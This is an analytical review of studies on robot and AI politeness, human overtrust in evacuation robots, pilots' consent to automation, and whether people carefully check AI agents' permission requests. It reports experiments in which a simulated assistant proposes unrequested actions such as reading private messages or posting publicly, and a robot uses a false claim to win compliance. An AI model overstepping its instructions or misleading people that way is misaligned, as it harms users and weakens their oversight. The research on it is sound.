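
People usually rate polite systems favorably on questionnaires. *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which people found polite robots friendlier, less intrusive and more enjoyable, and trusted them more.

The broadest evidence comes from eight table-setting experiments with 203 people in all. A robotic arm or a small wheeled robot brought plates and cutlery to younger and older adults, either in person or on video. Each participant saw three versions of the robot. One ignored Lakoff's three rules of politeness (don't impose, offer choices and be friendly), one followed only the first rule, and one followed all three. The researchers took "don't impose" to mean that a robot shouldn't act on people without first asking permission, so these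 experiments are more relevant to permission requests than the others.

Enjoyment and satisfaction rose with each increase in the robot's politeness. People trusted both polite versions more than the plain one, but trust did not differ reliably between the two polite versions. The gain in trust seems to have come from the robot not imposing on people, since offering choices and being friendly made it more pleasant but did not add much trust.

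These experiments recorded only opinions, so they don't show whether anyone would go along with the polite robot when it was wrong. A person might reasonably rate a robot higher for checking how many places to set, because asking makes it less likely to bring the wrong number. Participants also saw all three versions in turn, which makes the purpose of the comparison easy to guess.

In a pilot study, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved a mystery with a small talking robot that ran without human control. A neutral version mostly answered when asked, while a responsive one detected signs of frustration and offered encouragement and unprompted help. People who worked with the responsive robot reported more trust afterward, but they were not reliably more accurate.

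That resembles the pattern in which courtesy improves a machine's image but does little else. However, the responsive robot gave more help as well as kinder words, so its usefulness wasn't strictly constant. The sample was small, and because some people dropped out, the assignment to groups was only partly random. The advantage in trust also shrank when the robot had trouble understanding speech, which suggests that warm responses have less effect when the conversation breaks down.

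### When politeness fails to win compliance

The evidence is mixed on whether polite requests from machines get more compliance than blunt ones, as they should if courtesy makes machines hard to refuse. Kaptelinin and colleagues cite studies in which people were more willing to let a polite robot pass or take the elevator first, and one in which direct speech combined with polite gestures made patients more likely to follow health advice. But polite robots did no better than others at getting people through boring or physically demanding tasks.

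*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that polite appeals by robots worked only moderately well in earlier research. Commands sometimes provoked reactance, the irritation and defiance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose, but they also got people to follow a robot's advice and carry out tasks.

In an online experiment, 335 people met a delivery robot at an elevator too small to share. The researchers led some participants to expect a submissive robot and others an assertive one. The robot then asked politely or gave a command, and either went in first or waited. It was most successful when people expected it to be assertive and it asked politely before going in first. Politeness helped, but what people thought the robot was entitled to do also mattered.

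A delivery robot that asks people to give way is asking for a favour. People can agree out of kindness or because they aren't in a hurry, without believing that the robot is right about anything, so giving way isn't overtrust. These experiments test whether politeness makes refusal awkward, and provide little evidence about whether people believe bad advice.

Sometimes a more serious or mechanical manner works better. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews a study in which people complied more when a robot's tone matched the seriousness of the task. Cheerfulness would be out of place in an emergency, so a good tone for a robot giving safety instructions may be quite different from the tone people enjoy most.

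Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes research by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people rated more humanlike AI agents higher but were more likely to obey those that sounded robotic. Humanlike speech isn't the same as politeness, but the finding suggests that how much people like a system may not predict how much they rely on it.

### Why the results differ

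The experiments varied very different things under the name of manners.

| Experiment | People | What the more courteous version did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and Miller | 16 | Avoided interrupting | Higher trust and better fault diagnosis |
| de Visser and colleagues | 14 | Used a friendly voice, not a rude one | Lower accuracy |
| Guyton | 204 | Praised and apologised; did not blame | Same total trust; less self-reported reliance and slightly lower accuracy with the ranked list |
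| Manor and colleagues | 80 | Followed the student and reacted to finds | After poor searching, higher trust and more wrong answers copied |
| Table-setting experiments | 203 | Followed one or all of Lakoff's rules | Higher trust ratings; no measure of reliance |
| Heron and Lau | Small pilot | Encouraged people and volunteered help | Higher trust ratings; no reliable difference in accuracy |

The studies may disagree partly because they differed in whether people could see how well the machine was doing. Guyton's students learned after each of 200 trials whether their answer was right, so they could judge the aid by its record. Manor and colleagues' students got no feedback on their nine puzzles, which grew harder as they went. A student who couldn't solve one could judge the dog only by its behaviour and the search task. People who follow a robot through an unfamiliar building in an emergency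 can't check its advice either.

An experiment on a different surface cue supports this explanation. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether they contained a target. An automated aid gave an answer with a stated confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. The researchers told some students that the aid was an advanced "expert" system and others that it was an obsolete "novice" one, but it performed equally well under both labels.

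The aids differed only in their label, which had no significant effect when the images were clear. When the images were poor and the aid was 50% confident, students with the "expert" aid reported a target in an average of 15.7 of 24 images, compared with 12.8 for those with the "novice" aid. The "expert" label also led to more false alarms, with students reporting a target in 68% of the images that contained none, compared with 58% for the "novice" label.

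A label claiming expertise relates more directly to ability than a polite tone does, so politeness might have a weaker effect. But the same principle probably applies, and it predicts when each of the three views should hold. When users can check the answer, or soon learn whether it was right, competence should affect trust more than politeness does. Otherwise, they have to rely on other cues and may mistake politeness for skill. None of the experiments on politeness has tested this directly by giving feedback to only some users of a polite system.

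It also matters whether courteous behaviour makes users think better of themselves or of the system. Guyton's polite messages told students how well they were doing, and those students reported more confidence in their own ability. Students who saw the attentive dog learned something about the dog instead, and reported more confidence in it. Users could therefore become more willing to overrule an assistant that flatters them, and more willing to follow one that seems perceptive.

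Finally, several experiments compare good manners only with bad manners. Parasuraman and Miller compared patience with interruption. Guyton compared praise with blame in red letters, which told people they had cost the company a fare, and few designers would build a dispatching aid that does this. The rude group relied on the aid more, but without a neutral version for comparison, this could be because blame increased reliance, praise reduced it, or both.

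## Robots that guide people out of buildings

For about a decade, roboticists at Georgia Tech and Penn State University have studied how far people will trust a robot guide in an emergency, in real buildings and on screen.

*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes the usual procedure. A robot leads a participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. The participant does a small task there, such as filling in a survey. An alarm sounds, the robot offers to lead the participant to an exit, and the participant decides whether to follow. The researchers treat the share of people who follow as a measure of trust.

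The robot invites people to follow it rather than asking their permission. Its roundabout route to the meeting room gives people some evidence about its competence, but it might still know where the fire exits are. In most of these experiments the robot led people to a usable exit, so following it was not always a mistake.

### Everyone followed the real robot

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested 26 people with a real robot in a real building. All 26 followed the robot when the alarm sounded, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier.

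Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that most of the volunteers were students and that none knew the real purpose of the study. A hidden researcher steered the robot. When it was meant to look incompetent, it led people into the wrong room and circled twice before it found the conference room. The volunteers then read a magazine article behind a closed door while artificial smoke filled the hallway outside and set off a smoke alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had come in by.

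All 13 people who saw the robot navigate badly still followed it. Although the sample is small, it rules out a low rate of following, since the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 75% to 100%.

The researchers recruited 42 people in all, which leaves 16 for several exploratory variants. In one variant, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. People followed it in the emergency anyway. In another, it pointed towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Some people still obeyed it, and most did not take the safe route back the way they had come, though some of them may have stood still and waited for help. This variant is the clearest evidence of overtrust, because the robot's advice was plainly wrong, but it included very few people.

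Following the robot in the main experiment is easier to defend. The familiar hallway was full of smoke, and the robot was pointing to a real exit. It was labelled as an emergency guide, so it might well have had better information about the fire than someone who had just been reading a magazine. Its detour on the way to the meeting room was a reason to doubt it, but not a strong one when the alternative was to walk into smoke.

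Georgia Tech's account describes the robot's sign, lights and pointing arms but mentions no speech. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that several participants who knew of another way out said they followed the robot because of its sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT" and lit up during the evacuation. The sign made the robot seem more legitimate to them. Robinette's team suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under the time pressure of the emergency.

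So any overtrust in this experiment seems to have arisen without politeness, which counts against the claim that politeness is necessary for overtrust. The experiment provides little evidence about whether politeness can increase overtrust, because everyone already followed the robot and politeness couldn't have raised that number.

### Trusting the robot or the experimenters

People in a laboratory may also follow a robot because they think the researchers want them to. In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues discuss an experiment in which this clearly happened to some extent. Forty people came one at a time to a house at the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robotic assistant received them. The robot worked smoothly for some visitors, but for others it carried out the wrong instruction and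 sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

The robot then asked the visitor to do four odd things: throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop, and log in with a password the robot supplied. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy than the working one, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. Judging by a questionnaire alone, the robot's errors would have seemed to make people more cautious.

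When Salem and colleagues asked people to explain their actions, 26 of the 40 said, in effect, that they had just followed instructions. Eight mentioned that they were taking part in an experiment, and the true number may be higher because nobody asked about this directly. A few brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority. Others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher who had programmed it.

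The same doubt applies to the evacuation experiment. Volunteers who assume that a university won't let anyone get hurt might follow a robot that guides them badly, out of curiosity or a wish to cooperate. They trust the experimenters, with good reason, and may have no opinion of the robot. Researchers can't easily fix this problem, because an ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment that puts people in real danger.

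Booth and colleagues tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. They placed a small wheeled robot, steered by a hidden operator, outside the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories. When someone approached, it said "Hello! Would you let me in?" If the person kept walking, it added "Please!" Signs on the doors told residents not to let strangers in behind them, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

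This is closer to a permission request than an evacuation robot's invitation is, because the robot stays outside unless someone lets it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. The robot asked in the same polite way each time, so its politeness can't explain these differences. Being in a group and the robot having a believable purpose seem to have mattered more.

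Booth and colleagues count every admission as overtrust, which is too broad. One student let the robot in only to share a video of it. People also hold doors open for other people. In a 1999 test of airport security, undercover agents followed employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Other admissions of the robot are harder to excuse. When a member of one group asked the robot whether it had a card for the door, it just repeated its request, and the group let it in. In 15 trials somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those people helped it. Some of them may have thought of the bomb only later, when an interviewer asked what concerns they'd had.

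### Mistakes matter more on screen

Robinette's team had reason to be surprised by its result, because people had been much less forgiving in simulations. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) had people find their way through two on-screen mazes and offered them a robot guide before each one. About half reported trusting the robot less after it performed badly in the first maze.

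In that experiment, people's reported trust matched their use of the robot fairly well (a correlation of 0.745). But people were asked only afterwards whether they had trusted the robot when they made their choice, so some may have inferred their answer from what they had just done.

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) moved the test to a simulated office. Participants recruited online followed a robot to a meeting room, either directly or after a loop through another room. The robot thanked everyone for following it. Then a message announced a fire, and they had 30 seconds on a clock to get out. The robot pointed towards an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to a marked exit about as far away.

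Of the 56 people whose robot had taken the direct route, 71% followed it, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had taken the detour. People had clearly noticed the detour, since 98% of the first group thought the robot had done a good job of guiding them to the room, compared with 36% of the second. The robot's thank-you did not prevent the loss of trust, but without a group that received no thanks, we can't tell whether it reduced the loss.

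A single detour therefore reduced the share of people who followed the robot by 47 percentage points in the online simulation, but didn't reduce it in the smoky hallway. Real smoke may make people more willing to follow any guide. The simulation also had an obvious alternative, a marked exit nearby, which 85% of the people who ignored the robot chose. Online participants had no experimenter in the building to please, and a bad choice of exit couldn't hurt them. The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference was responsible.

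### An apology at the right moment

Robinette and colleagues then tried to regain the trust of the people who had been on the detour. The robot displayed either an apology for the slow journey or a promise to be a better guide. Some people saw the message when they arrived at the meeting room, right after the error, and others saw it during the emergency, when they had to decide whether to follow the robot.

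Neither message made a significant difference when the robot gave it on arrival. When the robot gave either message during the emergency, people followed the robot about as often as they followed one that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble during the emergency had no significant effect, which suggests that people responded to the words and not just to something new on the screen.

The evidence that timing matters is stronger for the promise than for the apology. Significantly more people followed the robot after a late promise than after an early one (p = 0.003), but the difference between a late and an early apology could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise to do better "this time" is concrete, whereas "next time" may never come.

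A third message, "This exit is closer", also worked when the robot displayed it during the emergency. The message was not really true, because the two exits were about equally far away. People had no time to measure the distance, so they had to rely on a robot that had just led them in a loop. This did them little harm because the robot's exit was as good as the other one, but the same willingness to rely on the robot would be dangerous if its exit were blocked.

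The results for the apology and the promise are the best evidence in the evacuation research that courtesy can make people rely more on a robot. Neither message contained information about whether the robot knew the exits, and neither made the robot more competent. However, the way the researchers chose which participants to analyse probably exaggerates the effect.

After the emergency, a survey asked people to pick out the robot's message. The researchers excluded the 29% of 450 otherwise valid participants who failed this check, leaving 319. The two groups that saw no speech bubble ended up with 56 and 58 people, each almost exactly an eighth of 450, so they probably lost nobody. If so, all 131 exclusions came from the other six groups, which lost about 39% of their members.

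The people who failed the check were probably not a random sample. Someone who ran straight for the exit sign without glancing at the robot would have missed a message given during the emergency, failed the check, and been dropped from the analysis. Because such people did not follow the robot, dropping them raises the rate of following in the groups given the message during the emergency, but not in the comparison group.

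The group with the late promise kept 33 of roughly 56 members. If 23 of those 33 followed the robot and, in the worst case, none of the excluded members did, the rate for the whole group would be 41% instead of 70%. That is still higher than 24%, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance. The true bias is probably smaller, because people who saw the empty speech bubble went through a similar check and were not significantly more likely to follow the robot than people who saw no bubble.

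### What a polite invitation adds

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, come closest to measuring the effect of polite wording in an evacuation. In their simulation, the robot first led people in a figure eight around office cubicles. When the emergency began, a crowd of animated figures ran toward an exit on the left while the robot pointed to one on the right that was equally far away.

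The robot asked all 240 participants, "Excuse me, would you like to follow me". A quarter of them saw only this question. The others also saw a reason, which was either empty (a placebic explanation), a reminder of the robot's role, or a claim to know the way. The researchers compared these participants with a group that had met a silent robot in an earlier study, Nayyar and Wagner's *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019).

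| What the robot's message contained | People who followed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No message (earlier study) | 7 of 59 | 12% |
| Polite invitation only | 13 of 59 | 22% |
| Invitation, "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Invitation, "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 | 32% |
| Invitation, "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 | 44% |

The polite invitation almost doubled the number of followers, from 7 to 13. But with groups this small, six people are not much to go on. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two proportions is approximately

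(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who followed and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. Here the difference is 10 percentage points, and the interval runs from about −3 to 24. The invitation might have had no effect, or it might have tripled the number of followers.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, each group would need about

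n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, which comes to 210. The experiment had fewer than a third of that.

The silent group is also a weak basis for comparison because it came from a different study. That study used the same simulation, but its participants signed up at another time, and the researchers barred them from returning. If the later recruits happened to be more willing to follow robots, or more attentive, the invitation would appear to work even if it did nothing. Comparisons among the four messages avoid this problem.

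Those comparisons suggest that the robot's claims about itself mattered more than its politeness. Both messages opened with the same polite words. Adding an empty reason to the invitation raised the share of people who followed the robot by 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding the claim to know the closest exit raised it by 22 points, with an interval from about 6 to 39.

Even that result is tentative, because five groups can be paired in ten ways, and making more comparisons makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. A strict correction for ten comparisons lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. The difference between the bare invitation and the claim to know the closest exit (p = 0.018) doesn't meet that threshold. Only the difference between that claim and silence does, and that comparison depends on the borrowed group.

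A second experiment gives some reassurance, because the same claim persuaded 25 of 59 new participants (42%). Nayyar and colleagues compared it with a long message in which the robot said it had learned all the exits and could use its camera to find the closest unblocked one. The long message persuaded no more people (39%) and delayed their escape by about 7.5 seconds.

People had little reason to believe the robot's claim to know the closest exit. The robot had just got lost, and its exit was no closer than the other. The claim had a similar effect to the "expert" label in Spain and Bliss's radar experiment, where people also deferred to an unfounded claim of ability. Nobody in these experiments heard a rude version of such a claim.

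People's later reports again did not match what they had done. Across the four messages, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but only 73 of 238 (31%) ended up in the corridor that led to its exit. Some may have started to follow the robot and then changed their minds, as Wagner noticed when he mapped people's movements in the 2019 study.

### Crowds and company

Nayyar and Wagner's 2019 study also suggests how large the effects of the situation can be. Its robots used only gestures. Some led people all the way to an exit, while others stood still and pointed towards the next robot along the route. About 60 people took part in each of eight conditions.

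| Situation | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that stood and pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd, no earlier mistake | 75% | 27% |
| No crowd, earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd going the other way, no earlier mistake | 45% | 2% |
| Crowd going the other way, earlier mistake | 12% | 3% |

After a robot had made a mistake, the share of people who followed its lead fell from 60% to 12% when a crowd ran the other way. With no crowd and no mistake, the share fell from 75% to 27% when the robot pointed instead of leading. Both drops are 48 points, nearly five times the uncertain 10-point gain from a polite invitation. This fits the view that a robot's competence and the situation matter more than its politeness.

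The robot's mistake made people less likely to follow it, especially when they had an alternative. It reduced following by 33 percentage points when there was a crowd to follow instead, but by only 15 points when there was no crowd, a drop that could be due to chance. Having an alternative may also explain why only 24% followed the robot after a detour in the *Timing is Key* simulation, where an exit sign was in plain view. In Nayyar and Wagner's office, people couldn't see either exit without walking some distance.

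Following a crowd can be rational. Nayyar and Wagner point out that people who are all running one way may know where the exit is. A participant who has watched the robot get lost has good reason to follow the crowd instead.

### Back to real buildings

Simulations are useful only if people behave much the same way in a real building, and Wagner reports that physical tests of his laboratory's simulated findings gave "mixed results". Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues had planned to test their explanations with real robots, but the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to postpone.

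In a later physical study, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm while 112 people were taking part in what they thought was an ordinary robot experiment. About 95% followed the robot to a distant exit they didn't know well.

*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail on one condition, apparently from the same study. The robot led each of 14 people straight to a room and gestured towards a desk. Four minutes later the alarm went off, and the robot turned and waved its arms towards the door. Twelve of the 14 followed the robot, although signs marked a nearer exit, the one they had come in by.

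This confirms that most people will follow a real robot when an alarm sounds. It does not repeat the most striking part of the 2016 experiment, because the robot in this condition had given nobody a reason to doubt it. The study mainly compared individuals with groups, and two ways of using robots as guides, so it does not show whether apologies, promises and claims of knowledge would work in a real building as they do on screen.

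If nearly everyone follows a silent robot in a real emergency, polite words can add very little. But most of the tests in which people followed a silent robot had no crowd going the other way. Wagner mentions an experiment by another team in which a physical robot tried to redirect people during a mock evacuation, and only about 12% followed it. Polite words might make more difference in that situation. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues predict that even empty explanations will be more persuasive under the stress of a real evacuation, when people have less attention for what a message means.

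In a talk announced in the University of Notre Dame's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Wagner concluded from simulations, virtual reality and physical experiments that people tend to overtrust robots. That fits the volunteers who followed a robot towards a dark, obstructed room, but it fits the simulations less well, since in one of them 88% of people declined to follow a robot that had got lost.

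His laboratory has been developing virtual reality as a compromise between the two methods. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) says that the earlier work left many factors unexplored and that physical evacuations are hard to stage. Penn State's *CAREER* page describes a related project, funded until May 2027, to build robots that detect when someone trusts them too much and use commands or explanations to correct it.

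### Should an evacuation robot be polite?

Wagner thinks these robots should look and act like authorities, with flashing lights, forceful gestures and commands. He does not recommend courtesy, and he thinks the robots should keep conversation to a minimum. Human emergency workers also learn to avoid conversation during an evacuation, because it slows people down. A polite question such as "Would you like to follow me?" could even suggest that leaving is optional.

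If an authoritative manner does make people obey a robot, it also makes overtrust more dangerous, because they may obey even when the robot is wrong. A lit sign alone seems to have given the 2016 robot enough authority for people to obey it. Designers who want people to obey quickly but also want some protection against the robot's errors have to decide how much control to leave with the evacuee.

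Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging or Waiting?*, tested one way of leaving people in control. Twenty people had three minutes to escape a smoke-filled school on a computer screen. They could earn money by picking up items on the way, but lost all of it if they didn't get out in time. Each person played twice, with a different robot each time. One robot headed for the exit immediately and came back only if it lost sight of the player. The other stayed close, showed the direction of the exit, and waited for the player to press a button before it led the way.

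The waiting robot's button worked like a permission request, though the robot never asked a question. In the first round, people escaped less efficiently with it than with the other robot and found it more mentally demanding. In the second, when they knew what to expect, they liked it as much as the other robot or slightly more. Waiting for approval therefore made escaping harder, at least for beginners in a hurry. Both robots had a correct route out, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra control would have helped anyone catch a mistake.

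## When a system asks permission, do people check or just say yes?

People sometimes check and sometimes just say yes. How often they check seems to depend on what the request shows them and when it arrives. In one experiment, people who had to approve every step of an assistant's day stopped about 60% of the actions they hadn't asked for. In another, paid testers in the middle of a coding job stopped only 14% of dangerous commands.

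A permission request can lead people to approve too much in two ways. It may raise their trust, since a system that asks first can look careful and considerate, and people who trust it more may check it less. Or people may say yes without changing their opinion of the system, because approving takes one click while refusing means working out what should happen instead. Users rely on the system too much in both cases, but making them more sceptical would help only if trust were the cause.

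Sceptical users can still approve a bad action. They may not read the request, or they may read it and miss the problem. They may also see that the action goes beyond what they wanted and approve it anyway.

### Pilots and management by consent

Aviation researchers studied permission requests long before AI agents existed. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) examined how well pilots use their veto under management by consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to withhold approval or step in.

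*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides such conflicts into two groups. In a goal conflict, the instruction is faulty, as when a controller clears an aircraft to "descend" to an altitude above its present one. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the instruction in a way the pilot doesn't expect, by doing too little, too much or something different.

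Pilots often missed the conflicts and so failed to stop the proposed actions, especially when they were short of time. They did worst on implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example of automation that does too much. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions already programmed for the descent. That makes sense if the aircraft will now land in the opposite direction, but if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the aircraft to meet those restrictions. A pilot who checks only that the runway has changed won't notice that the restrictions are gone.

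Olson and Sarter blame both the pilots' expectations and the displays. In highly automated cockpits, pilots tend to look at particular instruments to confirm what they expect, so they can easily overlook an action they never thought of, and the displays do little to draw attention to it. In one simulator study that Olson describes, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page showing an error still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

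Time pressure makes this worse, because hurried people use less of the available information and tend to stick with one strategy. Olson discusses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, whose crew had accepted an unexpected clearance for a straight-in approach. They entered "R" for a navigation point called Rozo, but the flight computer matched it to a beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The crew took almost a minute to realise that the aircraft had turned the wrong way, and it hit a mountain. They had given the instruction themselves rather than approving a request, but a hurried pilot has just as little time to examine a proposal from the automation.

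Making approval easier can also remove a chance to check. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, probably the same experiment, in which one system loaded controllers' messages directly into the flight computer. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice the impossible clearance to descend to a higher altitude. When the aircraft began to climb, some assumed the autopilot was faulty and tried to fix it. A pilot who has to set the new altitude by hand has a reason to compare it with the current one.

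Overtrust in the automation does not explain these failures well. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), a dissertation that seems to cover the same experiment, found that high trust in air traffic control and *low* trust in automation both contributed to missed conflicts. The effect of trust in air traffic control is easy to understand, because the automation was carrying out controllers' instructions. The effect of low trust in automation is harder to explain, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if pilots approved bad actions because they trusted the automation too much.

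### What a yes covers

The pilots' approvals were genuine, but they didn't always cover what the aircraft did next. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019), a conceptual paper with no experiment, uses legal distinctions to analyse similar problems between people and robots.

In the law they describe, actual consent is a person's willingness to allow something, and words or gestures are only evidence of it. Consent is merely apparent when the person isn't willing but someone else reasonably believes they are. A click on "Allow" always gives the system apparent consent, but it gives actual consent only if the user understood the action and was willing to let it happen.

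Sarathy and colleagues describe a head waiter at an expensive restaurant who asks a guest, "May I?" The guest holds out their arms, and the waiter takes their coat. Neither has mentioned a coat, but both know what the question means. If the waiter then searched the guest, the guest's consent wouldn't cover it. The pilots were in a similar position when the automation did more than they expected, except that they often didn't notice it had done so.

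Consent can also be reluctant. A taxi passenger might say nothing when the driver takes a route through a part of town that brings back a past trauma. The driver could claim that the passenger appeared to consent, but Sarathy and colleagues think a considerate driver who noticed the passenger's discomfort would look for another route. Most permission prompts record only whether the user agreed, so a user who approves wearily or under protest looks the same as one who approves gladly.

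Presumed consent applies when nobody has asked but the person would probably have agreed, as when a robot pushes someone out of the path of a car. An AI agent that acts without asking usually relies on presumed consent, and it may be wrong about whether the user would have agreed.

### An assistant that goes beyond its instructions

AI agents can send emails, spend money and delete files, so researchers can now test permission requests on people with no special training. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the United States, none of them in the software industry, supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

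One group approved or denied all 18 actions. For a second group, a language model reviewed the actions first, let eight of the required ones run and passed the remaining ten actions, including all seven extras, to the user. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

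The table shows how often people approved the seven extra actions when a prompt appeared.

| Action beyond the request | Approval of every action | Automated review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
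| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who were asked to approve every action were clearly not just saying yes. They approved 94% of the required actions but only 40% of the extra ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.8 (z(0.941) = 1.563, z(0.403) = −0.246), where d′ measures how well they told the two apart. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

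Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake. Someone with a flight to catch may be glad that the assistant offered to call the airport. Excluding that call from the analysis lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, but the groups stay in the same order.

People's earlier answers are better evidence that some approvals were careless or reluctant. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants which actions they would want the assistant to take on its own, ask about or never take. The 35 people in the rules group later received 56 prompts between them for extra actions that they had said the assistant should never take. They approved 24 of these, and 17 people approved at least one. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons when they saw the action in context. But a prompt doesn't guarantee that people will act on the preferences they stated a few minutes before.

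### Why people's own rules protected them least

The rules group did worst, even though its members had set limits in advance. It stopped 40% of the extra actions, including those blocked automatically, compared with 60% for people who were asked to approve each action individually and 54% for those with automated review.

The group's 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant asked them. They faced 245 extra actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 led to prompts. Participants approved 133 of the 199.

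If they had approved prompts at the 40% rate of the group that decided every action, about 80 actions would have gone ahead. Adding the 15 automatic ones makes 95 of 245, or 39%, close to that group's rate. So the rules themselves did little harm, and the difference came from how people answered the prompts.

The approval rate is high partly because the rules determined who got prompts. A cautious person who chose "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so the people who did get them were probably more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain the whole gap, because far more of the extra actions went ahead in the rules group, even counting the automatic blocks.

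Yan's experiment can't show why these people were more willing to approve. One possibility is that people who have told an assistant to ask first take the prompt as a sign that their rule is working, and relax. Asking permission would then make them more confident in the arrangement just when they need to be careful. But their ratings don't show such a change. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, and no rating of control, effort, uncertainty, understanding or willingness to use the assistant differed reliably between the groups. It looks more like people said yes without any change in attitude, although Yan didn't ask directly about trust.

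"Ask" may also seem safer than it is, because it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". For reading private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", and they then approved 32 of the 46 resulting prompts. All the private-information actions were extras, so "never" would have stopped every one without blocking anything useful. Choosing "ask" was still reasonable at the time, since people didn't know what the assistant would propose and might later have needed it to read something private.

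The comparison was only partly randomized, because Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group after random assignment had ended. Among people assigned at random, the share of extra actions stopped was still 25 percentage points lower in the rules group than in the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). The difference from automated review is less certain, because it isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants had no real money or files at risk, so they may have approved actions more readily than they would at home.

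### Agreeing to share data that isn't needed

When an agent asks for personal data, people also approve requests that they have good reason to refuse. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For each of 20 tasks, participants decided whether the assistant could share various pieces of information with other software, and whether it should ask again next time. In five of the tasks, the assistant also requested data it didn't need.

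Wu and colleagues asked people to work out which data certain tasks required. People let the assistant share unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it wasn't. Knowing what a task required therefore helped a great deal, but people still often approved requests they knew were excessive.

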